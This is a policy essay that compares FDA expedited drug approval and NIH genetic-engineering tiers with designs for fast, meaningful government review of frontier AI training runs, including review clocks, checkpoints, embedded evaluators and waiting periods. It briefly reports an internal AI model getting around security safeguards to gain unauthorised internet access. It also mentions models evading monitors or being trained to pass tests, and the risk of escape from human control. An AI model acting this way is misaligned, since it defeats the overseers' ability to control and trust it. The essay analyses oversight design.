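Priority review moves a drug up the queue. Breakthrough status saves time earlier by telling a company what reviewers want before it designs a trial, which makes it less likely to have to repeat the trial. The scientists with the SARS-CoV-2 proposal could have benefited from similar early advice. Of the three, only accelerated approval lowers the standard of evidence at the time of the decision, and in exchange the company promises to run further trials to confirm the drug's benefit.

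A drug can use several routes at once, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covers 32 accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018. Of these, 28 also had priority review and 17 had breakthrough status. The trials that supported the original approvals had a median of 164 patients, and the trials meant to confirm those approvals had a median of 520.

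Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of later safety problems in the 2017 study of 222 drugs. Smaller trials would be expected to account for part of this difference. It may also reflect the patients. More than 80% of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, and someone with an untreatable cancer can reasonably accept more risk than someone with arthritis.

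The promised proof has been slow to arrive and often disappointing. Of the 32 approvals, the FDA had converted 19 to regular approval by the time of the study. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 29 had become regular approvals, ten had been withdrawn and seven were still unresolved. Yet in only 20 of the 46 cases had the drug been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had evidently accepted some confirmatory trials that measured another early sign of benefit.

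One AIDS activist, looking back on the campaign for faster approvals, regretted releasing drugs "without obtaining rigorous data on their clinical efficacy". Once a drug is on sale, companies have less reason to hurry the trial meant to confirm that it works, and patients who can get the drug from their doctor may not volunteer for a trial in which they might receive something else. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still needs the agency's decision.

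### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced a national priority voucher pilot, under which it would aim to decide on selected drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs had received vouchers by November 2026 and that the FDA had approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual.

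A drug could qualify for a priority voucher by meeting a large medical need, but also by being affordable or by bringing manufacturing to the US. A low price or an American factory may be a good reason to want a drug sooner, but neither makes its safety easier to assess. The criteria also gave officials a lot of discretion, and critics suspected officials of favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance by cutting prices. Barrie (2026) writes in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* that experts consistently questioned how the FDA awarded the vouchers.

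Companies could submit an application in parts and had more contact with FDA staff, so some of the work was done before the review period began. The reviewers then sent their recommendation to a council, which discussed it with the agency's senior leaders. The usual FDA centre still made the final decision, and the legal standard for approval did not change. But the senior leaders had publicly promised answers in one to two months, and a reviewer who wanted four more months would have had to ask them.

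Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Presumably he meant it implied that they had been wasting the other eight or ten months. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program* reports that at a public hearing in June 2026, companies mostly suggested improvements, while several observers criticised the whole idea.

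The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. Reuters also reported that the council did not vet the two most recent approvals, and that career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. A fast track that depends on one official's enthusiasm is not much use to companies that have to schedule their work years ahead, and those that had planned around a two-month answer no longer know when to expect one.

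It is too early to know whether the quick reviews missed anything. None of the drugs can have been sold under a voucher approval for much more than a year. By comparison, the 2017 study followed its drugs for a median of 11.7 years, according to RAPS, the news service of a society for regulatory professionals.

### The recombinant DNA tiers

Drug regulators review every new drug, some faster than others, while the US rules for genetic engineering let some experiments go ahead without any review. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. They called for a halt to certain experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss how to resume. NIH issued its first guidelines in 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for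 this kind of research must apply the guidelines to all such work, whoever pays for it.

In simplified form, the current guidelines have four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| National approval | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat it, if it doesn't acquire that resistance naturally | NIH and a local committee must both approve |
| Local approval | Altering the genes of many microbes that cause human disease | The local committee must approve |
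| Notice | Putting up to two-thirds of an animal virus's genome into cells in a dish | The scientist must notify the committee, but can start the same day |
| Exemption | Many routine experiments with harmless laboratory strains of bacteria | Nothing |

The local group, called an institutional biosafety committee, has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It still reviews experiments in the notice tier and can require changes, but the scientist doesn't have to wait for it. For low-risk work, this removes almost all of the delay while leaving a record of who is doing what.

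The first guidelines banned some experiments outright, including the drug-resistance work that now needs national approval, and required special containment for many others. NIH relaxed them in steps from 1978, as scientists learned more about K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that K-12 survived so poorly in the human gut that adding a few genes was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only local oversight.

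Rules for experiments on people were relaxed more slowly. When human gene therapy began in 1990, a national committee examined every proposal. NIH gave up its power to approve proposals in the late 1990s and ended the national review in 2019, when the FDA had long been regulating the same trials. NIH has also tightened some rules. After the bird flu experiments described earlier, it set stricter containment requirements for H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between mammals.

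This worked because NIH wrote down its categories, so a scientist could look up the tier for most experiments in an afternoon. P3CO applicants had nothing comparable. The tiers were also easy to correct. If NIH had placed a class of experiments in too high a tier, it could gather evidence and move the whole class at once, instead of granting exceptions one laboratory at a time.

### What local committees missed

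A committee can review only what scientists tell it about. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. NIH penalised him only afterwards. The committees have also varied greatly in rigour. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons and was critical of the committee system, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes. It found that many could not produce proper records and that some seldom or never met.

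The more serious gap is that committees mainly judge whether a laboratory can contain an organism safely, not whether anyone should make it. University committees had approved both the SARS-CoV-2 team's altered virus and Boston University's Covid-19 hybrid, and neither committee necessarily broke a rule. A committee that belongs to the institution and knows the scientists can inspect laboratory facilities well, but it is badly placed to decide how much risk the rest of the world should bear.

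### How far the comparison goes

The FDA's review period starts when a company applies for approval, usually after five to ten years of human trials. About 90% of the drugs that enter those trials never reach the market, and the trials screen out most of the failures before the FDA reviews the results. Six months is enough, or nearly enough, for that review. Someone reviewing an AI company's plan before pretraining would have no trial results, and would need time to find out things that a drug company has to establish before it applies.

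Drug trials also measure outcomes that everyone agrees matter, such as whether patients die. Even so, the promising early signs used for accelerated approval often fail to predict a real benefit. Test results for AI models are early signs of this kind, and there are no large follow-up trials to show which of them predict harm.

Mistakes with drugs are easier to undo than mistakes with frontier models. Of the 123 safety problems that the 2017 study counted, only three led to withdrawals, and the FDA dealt with the rest through stronger warnings and other safety notices. Vioxx was withdrawn years too late for thousands of people, but the harm stopped growing after patients stopped taking it. If thieves copy a model's weights, or its developer publishes them, no regulator can recall every copy.

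The genetic engineering tiers relied instead on the fact that the E. coli strain K-12 hardly changed. Evidence from 1977 that it was safe still held in 1982, so NIH could exempt whole classes of experiments and leave them exempt. A test showing that this year's AI models are harmless on some task may be out of date when the next training run ends.

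## How a fast review of training runs could stay meaningful

The FDA can decide on a drug in six months because the company has already spent years collecting evidence. A review of a training run could also be quick if most of the work happened before the company needed a decision, but it would be useful only if the reviewers could reject the run.

A review is meaningful when reviewers have evidence that could change the decision, time to use it, and the power to refuse approval or impose conditions without being penalized. The P3CO group had plenty of time, but funders did not have to follow its advice. The officials who tested GPT-5.6 had a finished model to examine, but the executive order gave them no power to stop its release. FDA reviewers can refuse approval, but their agency can lose fees if it misses too many deadlines.

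*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 to "self-police", and that by December there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Under an accord like that, an outsider with excellent evidence and unlimited time could still be unable to stop a run.

### Why few refusals prove nothing

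Suppose companies plan 100 training runs, of which 20 would be dangerous. A strict regulator has a reputation for catching bad plans, so companies fix 18 of the 20 before applying, and it refuses the other two. A careless regulator receives all 20 unchanged, and notices and refuses only the two worst. Both refuse 2% of applications, but 18 dangerous runs go ahead under the careless regulator and none under the strict one.

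The changes companies make because of a review are better evidence that it is meaningful than a high refusal rate, which a regulator could reach by refusing harmless runs. Comparing a company's first plan with the approved one would show some of these changes, though the company could pad its first plan with things it was happy to give up.

A more direct test would be to give reviewers an invented application with a serious flaw and see whether they find it. A second team could also judge a sample of real cases without knowing the first team's verdict. Frequent disagreement between the teams would suggest that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the evidence.

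### A review clock

Deadlines limit how long a company waits for a decision. The company files its plan, and the regulator has, say, five days to check that nothing is missing. The regulator then has 60 days to decide. If it needs more information, it sends the company a written list, and the clock stops until the company replies.

The pauses are necessary, because otherwise a company could answer slowly and leave the reviewer with no time to read the answer. But a reviewer who is behind schedule could ask for a trivial document to stop the clock. Two 20-day pauses would turn a 60-day review into a 100-day one, and the review would still count as on time. The regulator could commit to sending only one list of requests and explaining how each item might affect the decision. An exception for new evidence of danger would be sensible.

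The review clock should also start before the file is complete, since the SARS-CoV-2 team lost most of its time before that point. A published template and a fixed time for the completeness check would shorten that stage.

The regulator also needs a rule for what happens if time runs out:

| Default at expiry | Effect on delay | How it could make the review empty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company can start on the last day of the clock | An understaffed regulator approves runs it has not examined, and companies gain by submitting confusing files |
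| Refusal | The company has to apply again | The regulator can stop a run without ever giving a reason |
| Extension | The company waits longer | The regulator keeps extending, and the clock means nothing |

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications, ten of them for dangerous runs, and has 20 still unfinished at the deadline. Those are likely to be the hard cases, so suppose they include six of the dangerous runs. Approval by default would let all six through, while refusal by default would stop them along with 14 harmless runs. A 30-day extension for the unfinished cases would add an average of only six days across all 100 applications and give reviewers a chance to tell the dangerous runs from the harmless ones.

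A single extension therefore looks best. The rules could require a senior official to sign it and publish the reason, but the regulator should not lose money for using it. If it did, reviewers would be under the same pressure that may have contributed to the rush of drug approvals just before deadlines. If the extension runs out without a decision, refusal is the safer default for a run that could do irreversible harm. The company should then be able to appeal and to demand a written explanation. Otherwise, a regulator could hold back a firm it disliked by not responding.

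### Starting early and having enough reviewers

A review delays a training run only by the number of days it continues past the planned start. A 60-day review that begins 45 days before the planned start delays the run by 15 days. On the $10 billion cluster in the earlier example, that delay would cost about $103 million if the chips stood idle, or $21 million if the company moved 80% of them to equally valuable work. If the company applied 75 days ahead, the review would not delay the run.

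This works much less well when *D* is unpredictable. Suppose a review is equally likely to take 40 days or 80, and the company applies 60 days ahead. Half the time it starts training on schedule and half the time 20 days late, so it loses ten days on average even though the average review takes 60 days. It would have to apply 80 days ahead to be sure of starting on time.

Companies will also want to change their plans after applying. If a change 20 days before the start restarted a 60-day review, the run would begin 40 days late. The regulator could instead reopen only the part of the review that the change affects. A company might then file a vague plan early just to hold its place, so major changes to the size of the run, its training methods or its security should still restart the full review.

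None of this helps if the application sits in a queue. Imagine that one team can complete six reviews a year and that companies submit four. The team seems to have time to spare, but applications may arrive together and some reviews will take longer than others. A standard queueing model assumes that applications arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around their average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and that the team takes one case at a time in order of arrival. The average time from application to decision is then

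1 / (6 − 4) = half a year.

The review itself takes two months on average, and the other four are spent waiting in the queue. If a second team of the same size shares the queue, the wait falls to about a week and the total to about 2.3 months.

The second team would make an even bigger difference if companies submitted five applications a year. The average case would then take a year from submission to decision with one team, but only about 2.4 months with two. If every review took exactly two months, cases would average four months instead of six with one team and four applications a year. Companies plan frontier runs months ahead, so they could cut the wait further by booking review slots in advance.

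With two teams and four cases a year, each team would be busy only a third of the time. This spare capacity makes quick answers possible, though it looks wasteful to anyone checking the regulator's budget. Even at $500,000 a person, a second team of 30 specialists would cost $15 million a year, about the same as leaving the $10 billion cluster idle for two days. The regulator may find it harder to recruit 30 people with the right skills who don't already work for an AI company than to pay them.

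Anthropic has proposed letting private organisations do the testing if the government authorises and inspects them. This would add capacity, but a company that could choose its own tester might choose a lenient one. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the testers itself.

### Criteria fixed before the money is committed

A regulator could publish its standards before a company commits money to a run, including which test results would lead to refusal and which to extra safeguards. The company would design the run to meet those standards, and the reviewers would check whether it did. This adds no waiting time and could save months of argument about what the reviewers want. Refusing a run later would also be easier, because the company knew the terms before it spent the money.

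Amodei's November essay on pacing AI development proposes that an agency block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, says this comes close to a "license to train" when combined with the proposed power to stop internal runs. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI surpasses people and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. But Parekh notes that they don't assign a government body to enforce the limits.

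The thresholds will be difficult to write. Westover, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

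That objection is serious if reviewers must certify that a model is safe, but weaker if they work from a list of reasons to stop a run. A regulator does not need a complete theory of AI safety to refuse a run because the weights would be easy to steal, or because a previous model of the same design evaded its monitors. Such a list would miss dangers nobody had thought of, so reviewers would still need some discretion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks contested judgements are unavoidable for now, but would rather leave them to the government than to the companies.

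Fixed criteria would become meaningless if companies trained their models to pass the tests without making them safer, or if the regulator relaxed a standard whenever an important run failed it. The regulator could keep the test questions secret while publishing what they measure and what happens to a model that fails. The rules could also require it to publish any exception it made, with the reasons. But they should allow it to tighten a standard after new evidence of danger, even if a company has already started spending on a run.

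### Evaluators inside the company

Much of a review consists of learning how the company works. Evaluators already based inside the company can do that while it is still planning the run. They can read the training plans, follow the early experiments and check security as engineers set it up. When the company applies for approval, the regulator would already have most of the information it needs for the review.

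Suppose evaluators spend 35 days of a 60-day review learning about the company and its methods, and 25 days judging the particular run. If they have already done the first part, *D* falls to 25, and the company can wait five more weeks before settling its design.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whole training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with them. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require frontier companies to have such evaluators. He compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

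Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about voluntary reviews, since evaluators may find and report a problem at Anthropic but can't order the company to stop training. They could still save a regulator a lot of time if there were one with the power to act on their findings.

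Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may also start to see things the company's way. Rotating them would help, as would paying them from an industry-wide levy and having someone outside the company make the final decision. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that even embedded evaluators may struggle to tell whether the work is safe if AI systems rapidly build their own successors. He also doubts that oversight based on regular reports would work, because so much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

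### Approval in stages

A regulator could approve a training run in stages. It could approve the first quarter of a 120-day run, test a checkpoint on day 30, and let the company continue only if the results stayed within agreed limits. It could do the same on days 60 and 90. A refusal on day 30 would waste far less chip time than one at the end.

How much the tests delay a run depends on whether training stops during them. If each test takes five days and the company pauses for all three, it loses 15 days, or about $103 million of chip time on the $10 billion cluster. If it keeps training, it wastes at most $34 million, and only when a test leads the regulator to end the run. With a 10% chance of that, the expected waste is about $3.4 million. Training should normally continue during a test, unless the model could do harm in those five days, for example by breaking out of the company's systems.

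*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The episode shows that a company can hold back training in response to a specific problem, although OpenAI made this decision itself.

A pause at a checkpoint is easier to accept than a refusal, because the company can save the partly trained model and resume later. The chips may sit idle, but the earlier training is not wasted. The regulator should therefore be willing to pause a run if it has not reached a decision by the checkpoint's deadline.

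Staged approval could gradually become a formality. At each checkpoint, the developer has less left to spend, so there is more reason to continue, and no single decision seems important enough for the regulator to refuse. Passing on day 30 should only allow the run to continue to day 60, because an early test is weak evidence about the finished model.

### Standing approval for runs within a tested range

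Many runs will closely resemble ones that reviewers have already examined. A regulator could define a range of computation, training methods and expected capabilities, and let companies start any run within that range on the day they give notice. Evaluators would check a sample of these runs. If a model turned out to be more capable than the range allowed, the company would have to stop and apply for a full review. The lowest tiers of the genetic engineering rules let low-risk work start without a wait in much the same way.

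Companies with qualifying runs would lose no time, and everyone else would have a shorter queue. If two of the four yearly applications in the earlier example qualified, the average time for the other two would fall from six months to three, even with one review team.

Training runs meant to exceed the best existing models would not qualify for standing approval, since nobody has tested anything like them. It would mostly help companies that are catching up and leading companies that are repeating something they have done before. The main danger is that small updates can add up, so the approval should use the last fully reviewed model as its baseline and expire after a few months unless the regulator renews it.

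### One waiting period for everyone

Amodei's best-known proposal from November is a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially. The proposal aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

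Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt, according to Parekh. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

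Anthropic's rule covers every model that advances the frontier, whereas the proposed law would cover only those with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the law by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant.

During the wait, a company can't use a finished model for capabilities research, but it can still sell the model and start training the next one with help from an older model. If a company produced a new frontier model every 120 days, a 60-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for half the time before the next one arrived, and a 14-day wait would keep it out for about an eighth of that time.

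A shared waiting period also keeps domestic competitors in the same order, so no company loses its lead by obeying. It needs very few reviewers and little judgement. But it doesn't require anyone to examine the model during the 60 days, and the company can use the model on day 61 whatever anyone has found.

A legislature could turn the waiting period into a review by having evaluators test the model during that time and letting the agency keep the restriction in place if the model failed. Because the company would have to wait anyway, a 45-day review would add no delay. Amodei's outline already contains most of the parts, including mandatory testing and a government power to block the internal use of dangerous models. These parts do not need separate waiting periods.

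### Too weak or too strict?

Several critics think the waiting period is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Anthropic's rule would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do, and objects that Anthropic won't adopt a longer wait on its own.

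Even 84 days is probably too high, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for this using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each successive generation of models. They are still much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger.

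Lifland uses the same group's modelling but looks at different milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These forecasts are very uncertain, but it makes sense that a small delay to every model would matter more than a longer delay to one run.

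Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. But Leicht thinks limits like this are fairly easy to game, and a company would have an obvious reason to relabel capabilities research as safety research or customer service. The disclosures might be worth having even without a cap, since they would help a reviewer notice a large undeclared run.

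Other critics think the proposals would do too much. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. In September he had suggested that fears about AI were overblown and "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. When Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

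Sacks is right that a fixed cost is a bigger burden on smaller projects. If a review cost a company $5 million in staff time and fees, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million run but 50% to a $10 million one. He was especially worried about the many small custom models businesses build for themselves. But according to Parekh, Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of those models would be exempt. The objection is stronger for a start-up about to reach the frontier, but the government could pay for its first review. The objection applies least to the plan's waiting period, which has almost no fixed cost.

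VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. An exemption broad enough to satisfy Sacks would leave other laws to deal with that danger.

Westover also uses the term regulatory capture, but fears a review so weak that it protects the leading companies from criticism. That is nearly the opposite of Sacks's concern, which is that rules will burden small companies and protect the leaders from competition. Both could happen at once if the paperwork was expensive and the reviewers never refused anything. A regulator could reduce both risks by asking for fewer documents and spending more time on tests that could lead to a refusal.

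Foreign competition is a problem for all these designs, since a wait imposed on every US company would not apply to foreign ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This would reduce the loss of the US lead but probably not prevent it, since Chinese companies also do their own research. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead, and so would require an international agreement.

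### Matching the designs to earlier failures

The designs solve different problems, and several would work better together:

| Earlier failure | Most useful design | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen scientists waited with no idea when they would get an answer | A clock with one limited extension, and enough reviewers to meet it | Weak evidence about the danger |
| The SARS-CoV-2 team spent over a year on exchanges before its file was complete | Published criteria and evaluators who know the project early | Disputes over new kinds of danger |
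| Refusal became harder to justify as developers spent more | Review before pretraining, then checkpoints | Pressure from the value of the finished model |
| Drug approvals bunched just before deadlines | Extensions that cost the reviewer nothing | Officials' wish to clear their desks |
| A company that accepted review alone could lose customers to rivals | One waiting period for all | Foreign rivals |
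| Low-risk research got caught in rules meant for dangerous work | Standing approval within a tested range | Work that someone places in the wrong range |

A company could complete most of these steps without starting its run late. It would submit a plan 75 days before pretraining, to a regulator whose evaluators had already seen the early experiments. The regulator would have 60 days to decide, leaving 15 days for a pause. Training would continue during the checkpoint tests, and the finished model would have its final tests during the 60-day wait. The company would lose time only if the reviewers needed an extension or found a problem.

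The schedule gives reviewers evidence and time, but a legislature would still have to give the regulator the power to stop a run and make its officials hard to dismiss for using it. The legislature would also have to give the regulator a budget that did not depend on how many runs it approved.
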